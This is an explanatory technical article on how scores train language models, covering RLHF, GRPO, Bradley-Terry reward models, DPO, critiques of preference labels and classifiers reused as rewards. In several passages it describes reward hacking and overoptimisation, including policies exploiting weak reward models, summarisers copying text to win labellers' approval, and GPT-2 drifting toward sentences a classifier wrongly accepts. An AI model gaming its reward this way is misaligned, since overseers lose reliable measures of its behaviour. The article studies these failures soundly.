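# Reward model design for aligning language models beyond human preference comparisons

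## How a score trains a language model

Reward model design is the choice and construction of whatever produces the score that a language model is trained to increase. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to give a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). This makes the model fluent, but a fluent continuation of a question may not answer it. Developers therefore add further stages of training. In one, the model imitates examples of good answers. In another, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

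The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the scores come from a second model that developers have fitted to people's choices between outputs. Developers were already using other kinds of score before RLHF reached language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) lists earlier work that trained translation and summarisation systems on BLEU and ROUGE, two formulas that count the overlap between a system's text and a reference text. Today the score may also come from a toxicity classifier, a model of users' ratings, a list of written criteria or a program that runs tests. The training process is much the same in each case.

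### The policy, the scorer and the objective

The policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. It is usually written π(y|x), the probability that the model writes output y given prompt x. Since the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A scorer is anything that assigns a prompt and an output a number r(x, y) that is used as the reward. A reward model is a scorer that is itself a model, trained on data to do the scoring.

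This is a simpler setting than most reinforcement learning. In a game, each move changes the position that the player faces next. In the standard setup for language models, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, one prompt and one output make up a complete episode, and a single reward covers the whole output. (Models that use tools over many steps are closer to the game: the reward arrives only after a long run of actions.)

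The goal of training is a policy that scores well without moving too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the outputs the policy writes for randomly drawn prompts. The second term is a penalty for distance from π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures this distance as the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over outputs the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the policy often writes outputs that π_ref would almost never write. The coefficient β scales the penalty. At β = 0.1, the penalty for an output that training has made a hundred times more likely reduces the reward by 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46.

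Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that drifts far from its starting point may come to exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model. Ziegler and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the outputs varied. In their tasks on writing style, it was also part of the task's definition, because people judged only the style of a passage and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. This last reason matters a good deal for a classifier that measures only one trait, since whatever it doesn't measure, including grammar and sense, has to come from the starting model.

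On paper the objective has an exact solution, which both Lambert and Liu and colleagues derive:

$$\pi^{*}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The ideal policy is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted by the score. If two outputs are equally likely under the starting model, but one scores 1 and the other 0, the ideal policy produces the first about 7.4 times as often as the second at β = 0.5 and about 55 times as often at β = 0.25. Computing this policy directly is infeasible because it would require a sum over every possible output, so training only approaches it in small steps.

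The penalty is less widely used than it was. Lambert notes that many developers turn it off entirely when they train models for reasoning with programs that check the answers. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, trains models to use tools in mathematics with a rule-based verifier as the scorer and no KL term in the objective. Training without the penalty is still somewhat constrained, because the policy trains only on outputs that it already has some real chance of writing.

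### The policy gradient

Training means changing the model's parameters, θ, a little at a time in the direction that raises the expected reward. Finding that direction looks hard at first. A program that runs tests returns pass or fail, and there is no slope to follow from a failing answer to a passing one. The policy gradient gets round the difficulty:

$$\nabla_\theta J \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\big]$$

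Here J is the expected reward, and ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes output y more probable. A is the advantage, the reward of y minus the average reward for its prompt. The policy generates some outputs, and the update makes the above-average ones more probable and the below-average ones less probable, each in proportion to its distance from the average.

Expected reward is the sum, over all possible outputs, of each output's probability times its score. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the scores act as constants when we differentiate the sum. The gradient of each probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over the policy's outputs, which we can estimate from a sample. We never differentiate the scorer, so it can be a neural network, a prompted language model or a ten-line script,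 as long as it returns a number.

Subtracting the average reduces noise. If every score lay between 5 and 10, training without the subtraction would push up the probability of every sampled output, and better outputs would gain relative to the others only because their push was stronger. This works over enough samples, but it is very noisy with only a handful. Subtracting any amount that does not depend on the output leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities must sum to one, so equal pushes on all outputs cancel.

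The policy is trained only by differences between the scores of outputs it currently writes for the same prompt. Researchers call such outputs on-policy. Adding ten points to the score of every output for a prompt therefore has no effect on training.

### One update of GRPO

Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the average. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm of the early RLHF systems, trains an additional language model to predict it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that extra model: it samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their mean. This saves memory, and Lambert describes the method as especially popular for reasoning tasks. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

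$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and a program that gives 1 to an output ending in 408 and 0 to any other. The policy writes four outputs, and only the first is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25. Subtracting it leaves 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The standard deviation is about 0.433, and dividing by it gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the first output and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three. (Conventions for the standard deviation vary, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Code that divides by three instead of four when averaging the squared deviations gets 1.5 and −0.5. The signs are the same.)

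Other groups of four work out as follows.

| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero, so the reward doesn't update the policy. (The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If the objective has a KL term, that term can still pull the policy back towards the starting model, because GRPO puts the penalty directly into the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. But the compute used to generate the four outputs is wasted. To address this, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) collects samples with nonzero advantage in a buffer and updates the model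 only when the buffer is full. Equal scores can mean that the prompt is too easy or too hard for the policy, or that the scorer is too coarse to separate outputs that differ in quality.

In the fourth row of the table, scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 produce exactly the same update as 1, 0, 0 and 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A gap of 0.1, which might be noise in a learned scorer, counts as much as the gap between right and wrong. The division also gives great weight to rare successes. In groups of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, a single right answer has an advantage of about 7.9. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division. Lambert sees a drawback in that too, because it gives less weight to prompts where only one or two samples succeed, and the model may learn the most from those.

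Every token in an output receives the same advantage, so a bad step in a right answer is reinforced along with the rest. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a reward model scores each step of the reasoning, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. GRPO also limits how far the policy moves within one batch, using a method taken from PPO. The objective divides each token's probability under the updated policy by its probability when it was generated, and clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1. With a band of 0.2, a token from the right answer gets no further push from the batch once it has become 20% more likely. The KL penalty separately limits how far the policy moves over the whole run.

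### The standard RLHF pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step recipe used to make OpenAI's InstructGPT. This recipe is the usual baseline for other kinds of scorer.

1. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and a pretrained model learns to imitate these demonstrations. The dataset had about 13,000 training prompts.
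2. Contractors rank between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, from best to worst. A ranking of four contains six preference comparisons (labels for which of two outputs is better), and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model is a language model whose final layer gives way to one that returns a single number, and training adjusts it until the differences between its numbers predict the contractors' choices, under an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model.
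3. The model from step 1 becomes the policy. It writes outputs for about 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels, the reward model scores them, and PPO updates the policy, with a KL penalty for distance from the step 1 model.

The process is practical because it needs people only in the first two steps. In the third, the reward model can score as many outputs as the training needs. According to Liu and colleagues, developers collect comparisons because many of the qualities they want, such as tone or harmlessness, have no single correct answer for a model to imitate, and people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

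The resulting score is a proxy reward, which the policy trains on in place of the quality it stands for. In InstructGPT, the score can differ from that quality for at least two reasons. The contractors had not written the prompts, so their reading of a request could differ from what the user meant, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. The reward model also makes errors when it predicts the contractors' choices. Lambert holds that even a nearly perfect reward model of this kind at best correlates with usefulness in practice, and enough training against it can make the policy worse while the score still rises, which is known as overoptimisation. Changing the type of scorer does not remove the gap between score and quality, since a program that passes its tests may still be wrong on inputs that the tests leave out.

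The reward model in step 3 is also usually frozen. Ouyang and colleagues allow for going round again, with new comparisons on the latest policy's outputs, a new reward model and then a new policy, but within each round the scorer stays as it is. There are exceptions. Ziegler and colleagues distinguish an offline version, with one reward model trained on the original model's outputs, from an online one, in which they kept collecting labels and retrained the reward model 19 times as the policy changed. *DeepSeekMath* likewise describes an iterative form of GRPO that updates the reward model between rounds. So a fixed scorer, one that does not change while the policy trains against it, is as ordinary in RLHF as it is with a classifier or a script. The alternatives differ from the baseline in where the number comes from:

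- An existing classifier, built for some other purpose such as detecting toxic text, can supply its output as the reward.
- A reward model can learn from ratings of single outputs, from demonstrations, or from users' reactions such as a thumbs-up.
- A judge, which is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade outputs, can apply written rules or a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry weights.
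- A program can compute a verifiable reward by a deterministic check, such as matching a known answer or running tests.
- A model can take over that checking when correct answers come in too many forms for a program to recognise.

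## Absolute scores and preference comparisons

The reward model in InstructGPT takes one output and returns one number, as a toxicity classifier or a test script does. It is trained only on people's choices between outputs, which don't fully determine the score.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices. It assumes that every output has a hidden reward, and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

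$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If y_w is the output that the person preferred and y_l the one they rejected, the loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

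Now add some amount c(x) to the score of every output for the prompt x. It appears in both terms and cancels:

$$\big[r(x,y_w)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_l)+c(x)\big]=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give a loss of 0.313, and so do scores of −5 and −6, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Every comparison is between outputs for the same prompt, so more data of the same kind cannot determine c(x), the constant added to every score for prompt x. The learned score therefore has no fixed zero point. If an output scores 2 on one prompt and another scores −5 on a different prompt, we cannot tell from the scores which is better.

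A trained network still gives each output a score, but the overall level of the scores for each prompt depends on the network's starting weights and on what it generalizes from other prompts. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that its scores averaged 0 over the starting language model's outputs. This sets the average for the whole dataset but not the level for each prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) raises the possibility of comparing outputs across prompts, which would set the levels relative to one another.

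A model that gives absolute scores is trained with a different loss, such as (s(x,y) − a)², where a is the rating a person gave to that output alone. If the rating is 0 and the model returns 0, adding 3 to the score raises the loss from 0 to 9, so the ratings do fix the level of the scores. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of model in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. On a standard test set, their best comparison-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, while their rating model mostly stayed within the 0 to 4 range of its training labels, where 4 meant perfectly helpful.

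An absolute score is only as reliable as the raters' use of the scale. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings from 1 to 7 that people and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, gave the same outputs. People gave a large share of the outputs a 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in under 5% of cases.

### Three harmful outputs

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's email account, and the policy writes three outputs that all comply. One gives full instructions, one gives partial instructions, and one gives instructions with a warning that the break-in is illegal. The scores below are invented, but the advantages follow from the GRPO formula.

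| Output | Comparison-trained score | Advantage | Harmless? (0 or 1) | Advantage | Probability of harmless | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | −1.0 | −1.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | −1.22 |
| Partial instructions | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Instructions with a warning | 1.4 | 1.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 1.22 |

The comparison-trained model ranks the three outputs and rewards the least bad, so the update makes a harmful output more probable. A classifier that returns 0 or 1 gives all three a zero, which produces no update. But most classifiers return a probability. In the last two columns, the classifier rates all three outputs as almost certainly harmful, yet GRPO divides by the standard deviation and produces the same update as with the comparison-trained model. An absolute scorer avoids favoring one of these outputs only if someone rounds its scores or removes the division.

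Giving all three responses zero is not clearly better than ranking them, either. If the policy never refuses, the zeros leave it as harmful as before, while the ranking at least pushes it towards less complete instructions. If it refuses 5% of the time, about a third of groups of eight will contain a refusal, and both scorers should then favour the refusal. Little is lost in that case by giving the harmful responses zero, and doing so avoids teaching the policy that a warning makes the instructions acceptable.

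Pairs of bad outputs are common in real data. Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, requires labellers to pick a winner. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, had three annotators relabel 160 of its pairs with "both are bad" as an option, and they chose it for a significant proportion of the harmlessness pairs. The Bradley–Terry loss cannot use such a label. *HelpSteer2-Preference* let annotators mark that neither response was valid, but excluded those judgments. Recording these pairs as ties doesn't solve the problem either. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a treatment of ties that averages the loss over both possible winners, which pulls the two scores together, so two equally dangerous outputs give the same training signal as two equally excellent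 ones.

### Where the level matters

Even when a scorer provides an absolute level, GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean, and the level doesn't affect the optimal policy under the KL penalty either. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, because that amount multiplies the weight of every output to the prompt by the same factor. The missing zero therefore matters very little when training on a single score, but it does matter when the score is used for something other than ranking outputs to one prompt.

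Filtering is the simplest use of absolute scores. A developer who wants only good examples for imitation can keep those that a rating model scores above 3.5. *HelpSteer2-Preference* points out that with a comparison-trained model, the developer can keep the best of ten outputs for each prompt but cannot tell whether that output is good. A rule such as "refuse if no output scores above the threshold" fails with a comparison-trained model for the same reason.

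A weighted sum of two comparison-trained scores doesn't need a known zero point, because the two unknown constants add up to a single unknown constant, which cancels as before. A non-linear rule, such as "reward helpfulness only when harmlessness is above zero", does need one. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) explains why developers might still want a non-linear rule. Suppose one output beats a reference answer 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Each output's two Bradley–Terry scores add up to about 4.39, so a plain sum treats the outputs as equal, although the second loses to the reference on helpfulness more than half the time.

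Their remedy is to supply the zero by hand. They choose a reference output for each criterion, subtract its score, and add up the logarithms of the resulting probabilities:

$$u(x,y)=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

If the judgments on the criteria are independent, this sum is the log-probability that the output beats its reference on all of them. That probability is now 0.81 for the first output and 0.45 for the second, so with a penalty coefficient of 1 the ideal policy favours the first by a factor of 1.8. The reference for harmlessness was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that", and for helpfulness it was the 85th percentile of 64 outputs from the starting model. In the experiments, this method beat the plain sum at every strength of KL penalty, as judged by an evaluator model not used in training.

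### Direct preference optimisation

The free constant also makes a popular shortcut possible. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on labelled pairs without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the ideal policy from the previous section and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is the sum over every possible output that makes the ideal policy infeasible to compute. It depends on the prompt alone, so when we put this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss, Z(x) cancels and leaves only probabilities that the model can calculate:

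$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The update raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, and it gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The policy generates nothing during training, which saves compute but means that DPO gets no feedback on what the policy would write as it changes. With language models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a 70-billion-parameter model started at 55.7 on Arena Hard, an automated test of chat quality. The best DPO variant scored 52.9, compared with 58.6 for PPO and 85.0 for REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method.

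### Four separate questions

Designing a reward involves at least four independent choices: who judges, what is judged, where the standard is stated, and whether the scorer changes during training. People often treat these as a single choice when they contrast "human preferences" with "rules" or "verifiers".

| Method | Who judges | What is judged | Where the standard is | Is the scorer refreshed? |
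|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, as in InstructGPT | People | Pairs, taken from rankings | In examples | Between rounds, if at all |
| AI-feedback comparisons | A language model | Pairs | In a written prompt, then in examples | Between rounds, if at all |
| DPO | Whoever labelled the pairs | Pairs | In examples | No: the set of pairs is static |

InstructGPT's contractors had written instructions, but the reward model learned the standard only from their choices. With AI feedback, a model reads a written standard and picks the better output, as in Constitutional AI, the best-known example. Developers can then train a reward model on these choices exactly as they would on human ones. This changes who judges and where the standard is stated, but the reward model still learns from comparisons, which don't set a zero point for its scores. DPO can use preference labels from any source. For example,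 a developer could run a test suite on two programs and train on the pair with DPO, labeling the one that passes as preferred.

A reward model can judge outputs one at a time even if its training labels compare pairs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls a scorer pointwise if it scores each output independently and pairwise if it takes two and picks one. InstructGPT's reward model is pointwise but has pairwise labels. A pairwise scorer requires a lot of computation in reinforcement learning because, as *RewardAnything* (2025) notes, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of outputs. A group of 64 outputs needs 64 pointwise scores, but 2,016 comparisons to cover every pair.

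Separating the questions also helps in interpreting experiments. If a rubric graded by a language model beats a reward model trained on human choices, that is poor evidence that absolute scores are better than comparisons, because the judge, the unit of judgment and where the standard is found all differ between the two.

### The case against comparisons

Critics of comparison-based training usually argue that a reward model fitted to people's choices will train the policy toward the wrong behavior, because raters reward surface features, a choice doesn't show the rater's reason, labels are noisy, and people disagree. Each of these premises has good evidence behind it, but it is harder to tell whether absolute scores would do any better.

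The classic case of raters rewarding surface features comes from the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues. After training on 60,000 comparisons, their policy copied whole sentences in 71% of cases on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written references 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The team suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. In samples of 30 from each dataset, the copied summaries were accurate 26 and 29 times, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by imitation. The instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. A rater giving marks out of seven under those instructions could have taken the same shortcut, so this is evidence about instructions and supervision more than about comparison. Ratings were more superficial than comparisons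 in some examples that Bansal and colleagues examined, where annotators rated denser responses higher but preferred the accurate response when they saw the pair.

Training on comparisons can even reduce the weight a reward model gives to style. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each trait added to a reward model's score before and after training on Anthropic-HH. Harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. But rewriting entries in a more positive tone still made the trained model contradict the human labels more often.

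A preference label also doesn't record why the annotator chose an answer. If the preferred answer is both correct and longer, the label is equally consistent with a preference for correctness and one for length. *RewardAnything* raises this problem and proposes written principles instead. A single overall rating has the same problem, and comparing many varied pairs can separate the two explanations. Annotators can also record their reasons, but this has helped less than one might expect. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators wrote down why they preferred an output. Models trained to write such a justification before choosing scored 88.1 on a benchmark, while models trained in the same format on only the choice of winner scored 90.0. The dataset had only about 6,600 tasks and the reasons were free-form, so collecting reasons in a more structured way might give a different result.

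A plain choice also does not record how much better the winner is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that correcting dangerous medical advice and correcting a spelling mistake might both win nearly 100% of the time, so Bradley–Terry would give them equal importance. The paper proves that no method using only such choices can always find the model a developer would prefer, because the choices contain no information about how to weigh improvements on one prompt against improvements on another. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that the shortfall can be large even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons.

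For example, a model might have to choose one style of reasoning for three problems that it can't tell apart in advance. Quick answers are worth 1, 1 and 0, and careful answers are worth 0.9 each. Quick answers win two of the three comparisons, but careful answers are worth more in total (2.7 against 2). Both results concern the worst case, and Zhao and colleagues accept that comparisons have worked well for following instructions and for safety. Better labels would not be enough on their own, because GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the scores for each problem, which removes the size of the gaps between them. In this example, it would favour the quick answers even with perfect scores.

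Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers how much they would pay to replace one output with the other. They collected over 25,000 such answers, which labellers reported took 6–10% longer than plain choices. In a test with 401 cases where labellers could also say which of two whole models they preferred, a version of DPO that used the amounts picked the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for ordinary DPO. These labels still compare two outputs, so they measure the strength of a preference but don't set a zero point for scoring a single output.

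Several studies have found noise in preference labels. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four outputs themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Yeh and colleagues checked the labels in Anthropic-HH against eight highly rated reward models and found that for about 26% of pairs, at most three models agreed with the human label. In *SEAL*, a reward model contradicted 26% of the labels after training on them. Both of these last two studies used models to judge the labels, and models can share mistakes. But Yeh and colleagues also had people re-examine pairs where none of the eight models agreed with the label. Among the pairs where the new annotators sided with the models, they attributed 64% to plain mislabelling.

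Absolute ratings are usually noisier than comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues first asked people for absolute numbers, but people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks with 100 crowdworkers each, such as judging the areas of circles or the distances between cities. Workers were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two, with the work split evenly. After the team converted the numbers into comparisons, direct comparisons had fewer errors in all seven tasks, for example 17% against 46% for distances, and took less time. But one comparison carries at most one bit, so their theory favours comparing only when its noise is low enough to make up for that. None of the tasks involved long answers from a language model.

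Unlike noise, disagreement between annotators remains even when everyone is careful. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate how ten people would split over each of 150 pairs of outputs. A standard reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 where the prompt had one right answer and at 0.57 where it had several. Adding a margin to the loss, based on ten simulated votes per training pair, raised the second correlation to 0.63. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60–40 split implies that the two outputs are nearly equal in quality, which is wrong if 60% of people strongly prefer one and 40% strongly prefer the other. An average rating hides the same split, and changing the format of the question does not settle whose view should count.

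### Ratings and comparisons of the same outputs

Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same outputs in separate rounds of annotation, then converted the ratings into rankings. The rankings and comparisons disagreed in 58% of 500 cases labeled by people, counting a tie against a preference as a disagreement. The researchers then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several outputs. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the model trained on comparisons gained 4 points and the one trained on ratings gained 5. Much of the apparent advantage therefore depended on testing in the format used for training.

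*HelpSteer2-Preference* matches the two kinds of label more closely on data quality. Three to five annotators per task rated both outputs, then said which was better and by how much, and 7,118 pairs remained after cleaning. The two kinds of label agreed far better than in the earlier study, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings, probably in part because the same people rated the outputs immediately before comparing them. When two outputs had the same rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so comparing picked up differences that a five-point scale missed.

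The team trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model must give the better of two outputs a higher score.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
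| The same, with the weights extrapolated further | 94.1 |

Ratings and comparisons scored almost the same on RewardBench once the comparison loss used the strength of preference, and combining them did better than either. But RewardBench tests only whether a model correctly orders two outputs to the same prompt, so having a meaningful zero does not raise a rating model's score.

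## Reusing an existing classifier as the reward

The easiest way to get an absolute score is to reuse an existing classifier. Researchers built classifiers for toxicity, sentiment and many other traits to filter or measure text. Each one returns a number for a single output, which is all that policy-gradient training needs. One well-documented early attempt used a classifier based on a children's comic.

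### A classifier from a comic strip

The American children's magazine *Highlights* has run the comic strip *Goofus & Gallant* since the 1940s. The strip shows two characters in the same everyday situations, where Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) noted in *Learning Norms from Stories* that this made the strip an already labelled dataset. They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the characters' names with pronouns, and labelled Gallant's actions normative (in line with what society expects) and Goofus's actions non-normative.

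They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model built for reading text rather than writing it, on half of the sentences. It labelled 91% of the other half correctly. Twenty people who tried the same task matched the comic less often than the classifier, 82% of the time, probably because they hadn't trained on the strip.

To be useful as a reward, a classifier must work on more than one comic, so the team tested it without retraining on *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, and on plot summaries from science-fiction fan wikis. Crowd workers labeled the sentences, and the team kept only those on which all or nearly all the workers agreed. The classifier matched their labels on 74% of the *Plotto* sentences and 65% of the science-fiction ones.

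A program that always gave the more common label would have done just as well on *Plotto* and nearly as well on science fiction, since the published precision and recall imply that about 74% of the *Plotto* sentences and 62% of the science-fiction sentences shared one label. The classifier had still learned something that carried over. Its labels correlated with people's at 0.34 on *Plotto* and 0.38 on science fiction, where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 on the comic. Further training on a small number of labelled sentences from each source raised accuracy to 84% and 87% respectively.

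### Training GPT-2 against the classifier

Two members of that team soon helped turn the classifier into a reward. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) used it to fine-tune GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. GPT-2 wrote a sentence, the classifier labelled it, and the update rewarded or punished GPT-2 according to the label.

In a check before training, the classifier agreed with crowd workers on about 81% to 90% of sentences generated by GPT-2, depending on the dataset, compared with 88% to 95% of sentences from the original corpora. It was somewhat worse on the kind of text it would score during training, which a test on the corpora alone would have missed. At 81% agreement, roughly one label in five is wrong. Training can still work if these errors are random, but not if they follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

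The loss in the paper is harder to follow. It starts from the ordinary loss for one word:

$$\ell_j=-\log\frac{e^{y_j}}{\sum_i e^{y_i}}$$

Here y_j is the model's raw score for word j, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the fraction is the probability that the model gives to that word. Punishment scales this loss up when the classifier labels the sentence non-normative. In outline, the loss for a sentence s is

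$$\mathcal{L}(s)=w(s)\sum_j \ell_j$$

where the punishment term w(s) is larger for non-normative sentences.

Suppose y_j belongs to a word that GPT-2 has just written with a probability of 0.2. The word's loss is 1.61, and a punishment that doubles the weight raises it to 3.22. In both cases, the only way to reduce the loss is to raise the probability above 0.2, so minimising it makes the punished sentence more likely, and a heavier punishment strengthens this effect. A policy gradient avoids this because a bad output has a negative advantage, so the update lowers its probability.

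The formula could still make sense if y_j belongs to the next word of a human-written story. The larger weight would then pull GPT-2 more strongly towards the human text wherever its own sentence had been non-normative. The paper does not make clear whether y_j belongs to that word or to one GPT-2 generated. Non-normative text became rarer, so the code presumably did something other than minimise this expression on GPT-2's own words. Nobody could reproduce the method from the formula alone.

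People labelled text from before and after training, with these results:

| Dataset | Non-normative before | Non-normative after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCstories | 58% | 23% | 61% |
| *Plotto* | 73% | 53% | 27% |
| Science fiction | 27% | 18% | 31% |

(The last column uses unrounded figures.) The method worked on all three, though more than half of the *Plotto* text was still non-normative afterwards.

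The largest fall was on ROCstories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life. The comic-trained classifier did not carry over to these stories, and Peng and colleagues had to use a different one, so the fall is little evidence about the comic. The transfer failed even though ROCstories sounds closer to *Goofus & Gallant* than science fiction does. Similar subject matter is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier will transfer, and a developer has to test it on each new kind of text.

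### Why the same classifier cannot grade the result

The human labels matter because the classifier also supplied the reward. Training favours sentences that the classifier labels normative, including non-normative ones that it tends to miss, and its scores cannot distinguish these from harmless sentences. On science fiction, non-normative text fell by 55% according to the classifier's labels but by 31% according to people's labels.

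Random error would not explain a gap in this direction. A classifier that misses 10% of non-normative sentences and wrongly flags 10% of normative ones would flag 31.6% of sentences when the true non-normative share is 27%, and 24.4% when it is 18%. The measured fall would be 23%, when the true fall is a third. Wrongly flagged sentences inflate both figures, so a classifier whose error rates stay the same can understate a relative fall but cannot overstate it.

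The most natural explanation is that the classifier missed more after training than before, because the policy had moved towards sentences that the classifier wrongly accepted. This would be a mild form of reward hacking. Noise in the human labels could also have hidden part of a larger improvement, and chance differences between samples may have contributed. Whatever the cause, the team would have published the 55% figure if it had relied on the classifier.

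### Sentiment and the wedding parties

The method isn't specific to norms. Peng and colleagues also ran it with sentiment and toxicity classifiers. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier trained a small classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then used it as the reward for a language model that continued passages of fiction. They also trained a model on people's choices of the most "positive and happy" continuation. Over 1,024 passages, people preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained with the classifier 77% of the time.

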